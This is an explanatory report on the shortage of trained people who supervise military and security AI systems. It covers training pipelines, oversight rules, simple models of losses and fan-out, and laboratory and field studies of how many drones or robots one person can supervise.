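# The shortage and training of people who supervise military and security AI systems

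## What operators do, and why trained ones can run short

Armed forces and security agencies use a growing range of AI-enabled systems that can fly, search, sort or aim with some independence. An operator is anyone who controls, supervises or checks the output of such a system during an operation. That may be a soldier with a video headset, an intelligence analyst at a desk or a civilian who watches a computer network. Training them takes time, and the systems can arrive before the operators are ready.

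By September 2026 the US Army was close to having enough small attack drones for every squad, a unit of about nine soldiers. It did not yet have enough qualified pilots for every squad, Colonel Gregory Merkl told reporters, although every platoon (three or four squads) could already fly the drones (Military Times, *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones*, 2026).

Merkl, who runs the Army's share of the Pentagon's drone-buying programme, was in effect describing a binding constraint, meaning an input so scarce that adding more of any other input does not raise output. If a squad has twenty drones and nobody qualified to fly them, it gains nothing from another drone but a great deal from one pilot. Once the squad has enough pilots, the scarce input may turn out to be batteries, radio spectrum or intelligence about targets, so one officer's remark about one month does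 not show that pilots are always the limit.

Money can buy drones from a factory, but experienced operators take longer to produce because recruits must go through selection, schooling, qualification and supervised practice. This training also depends on scarce resources, such as places where soldiers can practise under jamming. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* describes Army working groups with the Federal Aviation Administration and other agencies that deal with safe use of the radio spectrum and aim to ensure that troops do not first encounter a jammed link in combat.

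### Four jobs

The most hands-on of these jobs is flying one drone. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that crews often use as a single-use weapon, sees through the drone's camera and steers it by hand, for example into the engine deck of a parked vehicle. The pilot rarely works alone. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the crew behind one FPV strike in Ukraine at three to six people. The crew has a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

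Supervising several autonomous vehicles is different work because the operator steers none of them. The usual example is the "loyal wingman", in which the pilot of a crewed aircraft assigns tasks to a handful of cheaper uncrewed ones. The pilot might send one ahead as a decoy, so that enemy air defences fire at it and give away their positions. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) counted seven countries with at least one active programme to develop loyal wingmen, but these programmes don't prove that one pilot can manage a handful of aircraft in combat.

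Other operators work with AI decision-support systems rather than vehicles. This software analyses data and proposes targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. According to the Atlantic Council, the American Project Maven detects, tags and follows objects or people in imagery so that analysts know where to look first. If the software marks a shape in drone footage as a rocket launcher, the operator has to compare it with earlier images and other intelligence, then decide whether it is a launcher, a lorry carrying pipes, or something nobody can identify from that angle.

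The fourth job is in cyber defence. An analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks and responds to alerts, may see a warning that one employee's account has logged in from two countries within an hour. The analyst finds out whether the employee is travelling or using a relay service, then closes the alert, investigates further or locks the account. Software may already have ranked and summarised the alert, in which case the analyst is checking the software as well as the login.

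Experience in one of these jobs may be worth little in another. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always transfer to other types, and a similar caution seems to apply to skills. A force can have plenty of good FPV pilots but too few people who can question a target list, and a single headcount of "AI operators" would not show that shortage.

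### From manual control to judgement

Autonomy is usually introduced one task at a time. The pilot of a fully manual drone navigates, recognises the target and flies the last few hundred metres. Navigation software can take over the route, and recognition software can suggest which objects in the picture are vehicles. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone over the last part of its flight to a target the operator has chosen, so the pilot no longer has to do the flying that demands the steadiest hands. According to CSIS, navigation assistance and automatic target recognition are already routine in Ukraine.

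The operator must still decide, among other things, whether the target is the right one, whether the software is fit for the conditions (smoke, snow, decoys) and when to call off the attack. Ziller (2026), in *Building the Army's Human Advantage*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that the website Formosa Deportiva reprinted, argues that soldiers are moving from flying individual aircraft to supervising autonomous systems, validating AI recommendations and managing networks. On this view, the scarce skill is now fitting autonomous systems into a battle alongside infantry and artillery, rather than flying.

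Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe the same change as a move from control to command. They borrow from "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and trusts subordinates with the details. An operator of highly autonomous machines would similarly set the aim, the constraints and the acceptable risk, then monitor. The researchers acknowledge that several principles of mission command fit machines only in some contexts. Supervision is also harder to train for, because a supervisor who accepts a wrong recommendation may never find out, and so has less to learn from than a pilot who misses and knows it at once.

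A system has a human in the loop if it acts only when a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) makes a similar distinction for weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but the operator can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a specific group but a model of tank is not, so an operator who sends out a weapon to hit any tank of a given model has not selected its target.

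With a person in the loop, a system can act only as fast as people approve its actions, so more action needs more people. With a person on the loop, one person can in principle supervise many systems, provided that person notices bad decisions in time. Commanders therefore have a reason to prefer on-the-loop supervision when people are few or attacks are fast. The directive already exempts some on-the-loop systems from its special senior review, including those that engage materiel targets to defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks.

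American doctrine is moving in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an unpublished revision of the joint targeting manual that anticipates a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". These statements can both be true, because the manual's new chapter concerns future systems and the official was describing present ones.

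### How a force loses operators

Operators die or are wounded. Others leave the service or are reassigned, which also leaves the post without their skill. Sometimes an operator is still at the controls but has lost the radio link to the machine.

For a machine, a broken link can have the same effect as the loss of its operator. CSIS calls the link the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because most of them fall or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. But the pilot can fly another drone that afternoon, and the remedy is engineering, such as better radios or the "last mile targeting" software that Wood and colleagues describe for weapons that lose contact with their operators. From here on, a shortage of trained people means one caused by death, injury, departure or reassignment. Jamming affects it indirectly, by wasting drones and sorties and by giving armies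 their strongest reason to want machines that can finish a mission alone.

Reassignment is the least visible of these losses, and it is not always clear whether one has occurred. In 2026 the Army closed its Unmanned Assault Battalion, a 600-soldier unit assigned to learn from the war in Ukraine. Jalopnik's *Army Chief Chosen By Pete Hegseth Cancels Experimental Drone Battalion*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting about the politics of the decision, expected the soldiers to return to ordinary airborne infantry work after a final exercise. Army leaders, however, told Military Times and other outlets that the battalion was always temporary and that the Army wants drone skill in every unit, not just one. The Army has lost very little if those soldiers keep flying drones and teaching others, but if they return to ordinary infantry work, it has spent a year training them in a skill that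 will fade.

If Ziller is right that soldiers routinely operate drones as an additional duty, outside any recognised speciality, the career system makes the second outcome more likely, because a soldier without a drone career field has no obvious next drone post. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials setting up a new command for drones and robotics planned to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026. The command is not due to reach initial capability until October 2027, and building a corps of experienced people will take some years after the services receive that direction.

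### What the rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 makes training a condition of using autonomous weapons. The heads of the military services must certify that operators have learned a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures well enough to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, three senior officials must verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it.

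The directive sets no minimum number of training hours and no ratio of operators to systems, so a military service can comply by training a small group well and still have too few operators for its systems. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, which includes the check on training before fielding. The waiver does not cover the services' own duty to certify operators.

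The directive also covers less of the work than its title suggests. It excludes autonomous cyber tools, unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator guides by hand. On a plain reading, it does not cover the SOC analyst, the supervisor of unarmed scout vehicles or the pilot who steers an FPV drone to impact, though it would cover that pilot if the drone had terminal guidance. It is disputed whether software that only proposes targets counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition to include software that selects targets and directs weapons, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

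A revision of the directive may settle some of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, in a copy from June 2026, dates the latest update to January 2023. Also in June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the provisions above come from the 2023 text. The memorandum also ordered an AI curriculum for "relevant personnel" across the national security agencies within 120 days. That could cover intelligence analysts and others outside the directive, although ordering a curriculum does not provide instructors or give staff time to attend.

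A memo on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 shows the tension between fielding equipment quickly and having trained people to use it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, one of the memo's principles is that delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right personnel and training in place. But the barriers the memo orders officials to remove are approvals, spectrum access, safety reviews and legal reviews. Faster approvals speed up the delivery of equipment but don't by themselves make trained operators available sooner.

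Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover a soldier who checks proposed targets, but it may cover a border guard who checks a traveller's risk score. The duty was due to apply to the high-risk systems of police and border agencies from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved the date to 2 December 2027.

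### Two rival claims

Ziller argues that people are the limiting input. Without dedicated careers, assignments and promotion for drone specialists, he says, the Army will gain less and less from further advances in AI, because it will have capable technology but lack the people to use it. His evidence comes from the war in Ukraine and one American brigade's deployment to the Middle East. He argues for reform but does not measure how much output a given number of operators would add.

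CSIS draws the opposite lesson from the same crowded strike team. If one FPV attack takes three to six people, it argues, an army cannot hope to find crews for hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and software is "the only way out". People would move from in the loop to on the loop, and each would supervise many more machines. The difficulty is timing, because CSIS also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself. That is hard to reconcile with its later description of Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. CSIS also recommends including autonomy in training from the first day, because it expects users to remain decisive. Even with more capable software, then, armies would need some trained people, and the dispute is over how many and how soon.

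The two claims predict different things. If the supply of trained operators limits what a force can do, adding drones without adding operators should help it little, and experienced crews should do better than new crews with the same equipment. If autonomy is about to remove the need for most operators, each person should be able to handle more and more systems without a matching rise in mistakes that nobody catches in time.

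## Theory: the arithmetic of training, losses and supervision

Both claims depend on how many operators a force can keep, how experienced they are and how many machines each can watch. A short calculation connects these quantities and shows why a moderate rise in losses can do more harm than one would expect from the headcount.

### How many operators a force keeps

Suppose a school sends G new operators to their units every month, and the force loses a fraction L of its operators in the same month through death, injury, departure or reassignment. A force of N operators then loses L × N people a month. While that number is smaller than G, the force grows, and its monthly losses grow with it. Growth stops when losses equal graduates, so the force settles at

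N = G / L

To find how many of them are experienced, follow a single class. Of its G graduates, G(1 − L) remain after one month, G(1 − L)^2 after two months, and so on. Adding up all the classes that have served at least m months gives the number of experienced operators, E:

E = (G / L)(1 − L)^m

A higher loss rate reduces E because it shrinks the whole force and because fewer people in each class last until month m.

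The figures in this example are invented. A school graduates 40 operators a month, and the force loses 8% of its operators a month. The force settles at 500 people, of whom 303 have served at least six months. If losses rise to 12% a month, the force settles at 333, of whom 155 have served that long. The force shrinks by a third, and the number of experienced operators by about half.

The decline is gradual, which makes it easy to underestimate. Six months after the loss rate rises, the force still has 411 operators, of whom 232 are experienced. After a year it has 369 operators, of whom 191 are experienced.

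Training more people could make up for the higher loss rate, but restoring the number of experienced operators takes more graduates than restoring the size of the force. The school would have to graduate 60 operators a month to bring the force back to 500, and only 232 of those 500 would be experienced. To get back to 303 experienced operators, it would need about 78 graduates a month, nearly double the original number, and the force would grow to 653.

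The experienced share of the force is (1 − L)^m, which doesn't depend on G. In the example it falls from 61% to 46%, and once the force has settled it stays there however many people the school trains. Only lower losses or a quicker route from graduation to competence can raise it. Some losses are easier to prevent than others. If the extra four percentage points of losses came from reassignment, for instance, a personnel order could remove them.

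### How many systems each operator can watch

Fan-out is the number of systems one operator can supervise before performance falls. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to put the robot back on course.

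They illustrate this with a very simple robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Suppose it runs for 90 seconds before it needs help, and the operator takes 30 seconds to redirect it. During those 90 seconds the operator can redirect three other robots, so one person can keep four going:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose the invented force has 400 systems, each with a neglect time of 90 seconds. Its crew ratio, the number of qualified people needed to keep one post staffed, is five, because only one operator in five is on duty at any moment. The others are asleep, on leave, in training or busy with other work. With 500 operators, 100 are on duty and each supervises four systems. With 333 operators, 67 are on duty and each supervises about six.

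Rearranging the formula gives the longest check that fits, which is the neglect time divided by one less than the number of systems per supervisor. With four systems that is 90 / 3, or 30 seconds, and with six it is 90 / 5, or 18 seconds. A one-third fall in staff therefore cuts the time for each check by 40%. If the force then bought another 100 systems and trained nobody, each check could last only about 14 seconds.

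These figures are the time available, which may be less than the time an operator needs. That need also tends to grow with the number of systems. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. Choosing takes longer with more robots to search through. Understanding also becomes harder, because the operator has to rebuild a picture of each robot's surroundings after every switch. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this limits fan-out however capable the robots become.

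Software can choose the next robot for the operator, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard whichever camera has detected the most movement, so in a windstorm the guard sees trees in the car park.

Neglect time can mislead too. It falls when the terrain is difficult or when operators distrust the robot and step in sooner than they need to. A designer can lengthen it just by making the robot slower. A more serious problem for weapons is that it depends on some measure of how well the machine is doing. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its goal quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a drone flying smoothly towards the wrong vehicle may give its operator no sign that it needs attention.

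The basic formula also assumes that the operator turns to each system the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that systems spend waiting. A system may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. The corrected formula is

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

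In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, 12 people each supervised four uncrewed aircraft. Correcting for waiting time cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. Most of the waiting came from problems that operators had failed to notice. The sample was small, with 12 people spread over four designs, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the numbers elsewhere, but the logic of the correction doesn't depend on them. If each problem in the invented example waits ten seconds before the operator gets to it, 20 seconds remain for a check with four systems and eight with six. The time left with six would probably be even shorter, because busier operators would let problems wait longer.

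Cummings and Mitchell describe their formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast. One reason for caution is that full fan-out leaves an operator no spare time, and earlier studies they cite found that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than 70% of the time. To stay within 70%, even with no waiting, each check could last at most about 19 seconds with four systems and 12 seconds with six.

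### Why the force recovers slowly

In the model so far, the force can choose how many people graduate. In practice, the school needs instructors, who come from the same pool of experienced people as the best operators.

If the invented school needs 60 experienced instructors to graduate 40 people a month, 243 experienced operators are left for everything else at the lower loss rate and 95 at the higher rate. Raising output to 60 graduates a month would immediately take another 30 experienced people away from operations, but the first extra graduates would become experienced only after the course and six months of service.

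A commander under pressure may prefer to send instructors back to operations instead, as the US Air Force has done with some of its drone instructors. If 20 of the 60 instructors go back, the school's output drops to about 27 graduates a month and the force shrinks towards 222 operators. The units gain 20 good people immediately but eventually have 111 fewer in total.

The second bottleneck, after graduation, is a unit's absorption capacity, which is the number of new graduates it can turn into experienced operators in a given time. The best-studied case is fighter pilots. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US Air Force, published *The Air Force Pilot Shortage* (Taylor, Moore and Roll, 2000), which explains how a shortage of experienced pilots can slow the training of new ones.

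At the time, a new fighter pilot needed 500 hours in the aircraft to count as experienced, which normally took two and a half to three years in an operational squadron. Almost every training flight had to include an experienced pilot, so when a squadron had fewer of them, each had to fly more. The squadron could fly only a limited number of sorties, so once experienced pilots made up less than about 60% of its pilots, new pilots got less than an equal share of the flying.

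Taylor and colleagues consider a squadron in which only a third of the pilots are experienced. Its new pilots fly just under 13 hours a month instead of 17, so they need more than 42 months instead of 32 to reach 500 hours. The next graduates arrive in the meantime, and the experienced share falls again. Taylor and colleagues calculated that with 370 new fighter pilots entering the units each year, this share would eventually fall below 25%.

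They concluded that if squadrons could not fly more, the only sure way to preserve their level of experience was to send them fewer new pilots, even during a pilot shortage. Air Force leaders partly accepted this in April 1999. They cut the output of the fighter schools to 330 pilots a year and planned to send 30 of them to Guard and Reserve units, where nearly everyone was already experienced. According to a DefenceTalk account of RAND's modelling, a working group set up in 2006 concluded that units could absorb only about 200 new pilots a year.

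The Air Force was still nearly 1,850 pilots short in 2024, and 1,142 of the vacancies were for fighter pilots, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force needs more fighter pilots for more airpower, report says* (2025). *Hurry Up and Wait* (Lara, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at RAND's graduate school, reports that more than 900 trainees were waiting to start training in August 2023, about a quarter of whom had already waited over nine months, so a lack of recruits was not the cause. Lara adds that, until recently, the Air Force could not hire experienced pilots from civilian life, though its own pilots could leave for the airlines. It therefore had to train its own, which required experienced pilots.

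In the invented force, the same slowdown would lengthen the time needed to gain experience from six months to eight. At the higher loss rate, this delay alone would cut the number of experienced operators from 155 to 120. Each would have nearly two novices to train, whereas before losses rose there were about two novices for every three experienced operators.

Drone units may partly avoid this bottleneck. Flying hours in a fighter are scarce and expensive, while an FPV pilot can practise on a simulator or with a cheap drone. The FPV pilot may learn in months what takes a fighter pilot years. But the bottleneck appears wherever novices need feedback from people who are in short supply. An analyst learning to question a proposed target, for example, needs a colleague who can explain why a shape in an image wasn't a rocket launcher.

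### The supervisor's lost practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic argument against the idea that automation can relieve the training bottleneck by reducing the skill operators need. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. A failure is likely to be an unusual situation, which demands more skill than routine work. But operators kept their skill by doing the routine work, so automation removes the practice they need to supervise it.

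Bainbridge applies this to judgement as well as manual control. People learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they forget much of what they learn only in a classroom. They also need to understand what is happening now. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over within seconds can't do that.

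Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. If an organisation installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person supervising it also has no good way to check those decisions as they happen, beyond judging whether they look acceptable.

The damage may not show at first, because the earliest supervisors of an automated system are often former manual operators who still have skills their successors will lack. In the invented force, only 68 of the original 500 operators would remain after two years at the lower loss rate, and only 23 at the higher rate. An early trial of an autonomous drone, with supervisors who used to fly by hand, could therefore produce better results than later crews will achieve.

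Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. A force might then need fewer operators but have to spend more time and money training each one, so automation would do little to help a force whose schools are already full.

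Her paper is a short argument built on other people's studies, and it doesn't show how fast skills fade or how much practice is enough. It also allows an important exception for processes that can stop quickly and with little loss, because the machine can then shut itself down without an operator stepping in. A scout drone that can turn for home is close to that case, but an air-defence battery facing incoming missiles is not. Some manual skills may also stop mattering. If no one will ever steer the drone by hand again, the operator can forget how without harm, although someone still has to recognise a bad target.

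### Four responses to a shortage

A force without enough operators can use fewer systems, assign more systems to each operator, lower the qualification standard or delegate more to the machine. The table shows the effect of each response on the invented force after losses have risen to 12%. It leaves out waiting time.

| Response | Systems in use | Systems per operator on duty | Longest check | Time alone between checks |
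|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (losses still at 8%) | 400 | 4 | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Use fewer systems | 267 | 4 | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Give each person more | 400 | 6 | 18 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Lower the standard | 400 | 4 | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Delegate more to the machine | 400 | 6 | 30 seconds | 150 seconds |

Using fewer systems protects oversight best, because operators keep their 30 seconds, their full training and their authority to decide. But a third of the systems stay on the ground, and a commander whose troops are under attack may reasonably think that this will lead to more deaths than hurried checks would.

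Giving each person more systems to supervise is the easiest response because it needs no new equipment, course or rule. Oversight can look unchanged, since a person still approves every action. But in 18 seconds, an operator may have time to read the software's recommendation and no time to look for evidence against it. That makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence gives reason to question it.

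Lowering the standard is harder to detect. If the invented school cuts its course by a third, the same instructors can graduate 60 people a month, and the force returns to 500. Every number in that row of the table matches the original, but 268 of the 500 operators have less than six months' service, compared with 197 before, and they arrived with less training.

A force can also change what it counts as experience. If the invented force accepts four months instead of six, its count of experienced operators rises from 155 to 200 without anyone becoming more skilled. The US Air Force has changed its definition for fighter pilots more than once. Walsh, Taylor and Ausink (2019), in *Independent Review and Assessment of the Air Force Ready Aircrew Program*, found in simulations that a definition adopted in 2018, based on the number of sorties flown, might lengthen the time pilots needed to qualify.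 Lara later simulated removing a minimum number of sorties and found that squadrons could produce experienced pilots somewhat faster. The change may have been sensible if the minimum was a poor guide to skill, but Lara's simulation can't settle that because it measures how quickly pilots qualify, not how well they fly afterwards.

Delegating more to the machine lengthens the time it can run alone. In the example, a neglect time of 150 seconds would let each operator watch six systems and still spend 30 seconds on every check, but each system would act for an extra minute without anyone looking at it.

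Delegation can also move the operator from in the loop to on the loop. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds. This should have nearly eliminated waiting, but correcting for it still cut predicted capacity by 36%, because operators overlooked other problems. If Bainbridge is right, these operators would also get worse at their job over time.

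There is still a good case for delegation. Cummings and Mitchell note that high levels of automation often work best for rigid tasks that rarely go wrong. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than a tired novice with 18 seconds to decide could reduce the total number of errors, even with a weaker human check. Whether the weaker check is worth accepting depends largely on which mistakes remain and whether a person would have caught them.

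None of these responses restores the experienced share of the force, which stays at 46% in every case once the force has settled.

### Testing the assumptions

The model applies the same loss rate to everyone, but real losses are uneven. Taylor and colleagues report that close to 70% of Air Force pilots were leaving when their first service commitment ended, typically in their tenth year. In war, the newest people may be the most likely to die.

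Uneven loss rates alone make little difference to the number of experienced operators. If the force still has 500 operators and still loses 8% a month overall, but novices leave at 12% and experienced operators at about 6%, it has 321 experienced operators instead of 303. If novices leave at 4% and experienced operators at 11%, it has 283.

The model is too optimistic in holding the loss rate at 12%, because a rate that rises with inexperience would do much more damage. Taylor and colleagues mention strong evidence from past wars that inexperienced units suffered more losses than enemy action alone could explain. If the same is true of drone crews, the loss rate will climb above 12% as experience falls, and the invented force will settle below 333. At 15%, for example, it would settle at 267 operators, only 101 of them experienced.

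The model also equates months of service with experience, but people learn more in six months with a unit that flies every day than with one that flies less because it has no spare batteries. Lara's simulation avoids part of this problem by tracking each pilot in a squadron through training flights, so that delays and backlogs can build up.

The assumption that operators are interchangeable is weaker still, because even within one job an experienced operator may handle more systems than a novice. Suppose experienced operators can each watch six systems and novices three. When losses rise from 8% to 12%, the invented force's headcount falls by a third, but the number of systems it can supervise falls by 39%, from about 480 to about 290.

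The fan-out formulas also assume that the machines are identical and independent. Olsen and Goodrich warn that supervising mixed types takes more effort, because the operator has to remember what each one can do. Systems in combat are not independent either. When an attack begins, all six of an operator's systems may need a decision within the same few seconds, and five of them will have to wait.

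## Experiments on how many systems one person can supervise

Experiments can replace some of these invented figures with measured ones. In the oldest experiments, people watched a single display for something that rarely happened, a simpler job than supervising six drones.

### Watching for rare events

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth looked into it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts how he studied the operators' working conditions and then reproduced them in a laboratory. A pointer moved round a blank white background in small regular steps, like the second hand of a clock, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Observers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply in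 the first half hour and more slowly after that, and the air force shortened its radar watches.

Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge gave it as one reason for doubting that people can supervise an automated system well.

Hemmerich and colleagues later pointed out that the steep early drop describes the group average, and that few individuals follow it closely. It is also unclear what declines. An observer may stop noticing the signal, or may still notice it but want more evidence before reporting it. Several recent studies find that growing caution and brief lapses of attention predict the decline better than loss of sensitivity does. If that is right, an operator late in a watch may notice something odd and not report it. Clearer rules about when to report might help with caution, but they would do little for lapses.

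Researchers also disagree about the cause of the decline. Some think watching exhausts people because it is hard work, and others think it is dull and people's minds wander. There is evidence for both. One experiment found a decline under light and heavy loads but none under a moderate load, although Hemmerich and colleagues note that this result does not always replicate. Rest breaks and control over the pace of the task help, while rewards help only briefly.

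The psychologist Peter Hancock has gone further, arguing that laboratories create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to do a pointless task. But studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring have found similar declines in realistic conditions. A study of people reading mammograms, where a miss could be fatal, found no loss of sensitivity over time. Half an hour is therefore a warning sign for shift planners, not a fixed limit. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* credits Parasuraman and Davies with a classification of tasks in which a task's demands affect whether, how soon and how far detection declines.

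### Several vehicles in the laboratory

A person who supervises several vehicles has more to do than Mackworth's observers, at least while the vehicles need help. The Predator and the Shadow, two American military drones in wide use in 2007, each needed a crew of two, and the Pentagon wanted to know when one person could fly several. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the experiments of the time. The studies it compared gave answers from one to twelve vehicles per person.

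| Vehicles per operator | Simulated vehicles | The operator's job |
|---|---|---|
| 1, possibly 2 | Small reconnaissance drones | Navigating and running the sensors, with alerts and some automation |
| Up to 4 | Drones | Approving or vetoing the software's decisions |
| 4 | Combat drones | Accepting, rejecting or replacing proposed plans |
| 5 | Combat drones attacking air defences | Managing the mission with software that helps with decisions |
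| 8 | Munitions that search an area for targets | Setting goals |
| 12 | Tomahawk cruise missiles | Managing the mission while the missiles fly and navigate |

The number of systems one person can supervise rises in these experiments mainly because the person has less to do for each one. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues divide control of a drone into three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable, the next follows a route, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so a person who has to fly by hand gives that task priority and has little attention left for anything else. The operator in the Tomahawk study worked only in the outermost loop. The figure for search munitions assumes even more automation, with the munitions detecting targets and dividing the work among themselves, which no fielded munition could do at the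 time.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues doubt that these numbers are meaningfully comparable, because the studies differ in what they count as control and how much they automate. Nearly two decades later, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* and call a universal limit impractical to define.

The studies are more useful for showing where performance broke down. Dixon and colleagues found that one person could run a single small drone with the right aids, but that two would be feasible only if the automation was reliable. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues, operators of an unreliable system trusted it less as the number of drones grew. In the study that arrived at five combat drones, the pace of events mattered most. Operators did well with any version of the software when little was happening, but their performance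 fell when a lot was happening. A trial in a quiet scenario can therefore overstate how many drones one person can supervise in a busy one.

Experiments conflict on whether a person should be in the loop, where the software waits for approval before acting, or on the loop, where it acts unless the person vetoes it. Ruff and colleagues found that people supervising up to four drones performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more when the software waited for approval. Cummings and Mitchell had earlier found that a veto arrangement could improve performance when the task was to schedule and carry out high-level actions. Both results may hold if approval keeps people informed as long as they can keep up with the requests. As requests multiply, delays would grow and a veto could become the better choice, though people would check less.

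### When the number changes suddenly

Most of these studies kept the number of vehicles constant. In a real operation, drones crash or join late, and a supervisor may take over a wounded colleague's vehicles mid-mission. Hunt and colleagues tested such changes with 34 people recruited online. Each participant watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the mental effort from one to seven.

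The first 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by two at most from one clip to the next. These small changes made little difference to accuracy but did affect how much effort people reported. A clip with ten drones tended to feel harder after one with twelve than after one with eight, as if some of the earlier strain had carried over. The other 18 people saw between 8 and 24 drones, with larger changes between clips. Their accuracy fell when the number rose by eight and improved when it dropped by eight.

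The carry-over in reported effort disappeared with the bigger jumps. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental reset and take it as support for their hypothesis that bigger jumps have bigger effects on workload. That is odd, because the measured differences in workload got smaller. With so few participants, the disappearance may be due to chance. The loss of accuracy after a big increase is more useful to a unit that is short of operators, since it suggests that taking over a colleague's drones all at once reduces accuracy by more than the larger total alone would. But the participants were members of the public who watched clips and gave no orders. Hunt and colleagues say that software could do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

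### One commander and a hundred robots

The strongest evidence that one person can supervise large numbers of systems comes from a field exercise with real machines. In OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, two teams built swarms of small ground robots and drones for operations in towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied their own team at the final exercise, held at an Army training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, they conclude emphatically that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

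The commander stood in an upstairs room and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site. The commander picked "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building, from a menu. Software called the dispatcher then chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. The team had also written mission plans in advance, which the commander could launch in stages. A typical mission was to gather intelligence about the site, locate a mock high-value target and secure it.

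Only two people served as commander. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours in a typical week. They had about as much experience with it as anyone could, so the exercise cannot show how a newly trained soldier would have managed.

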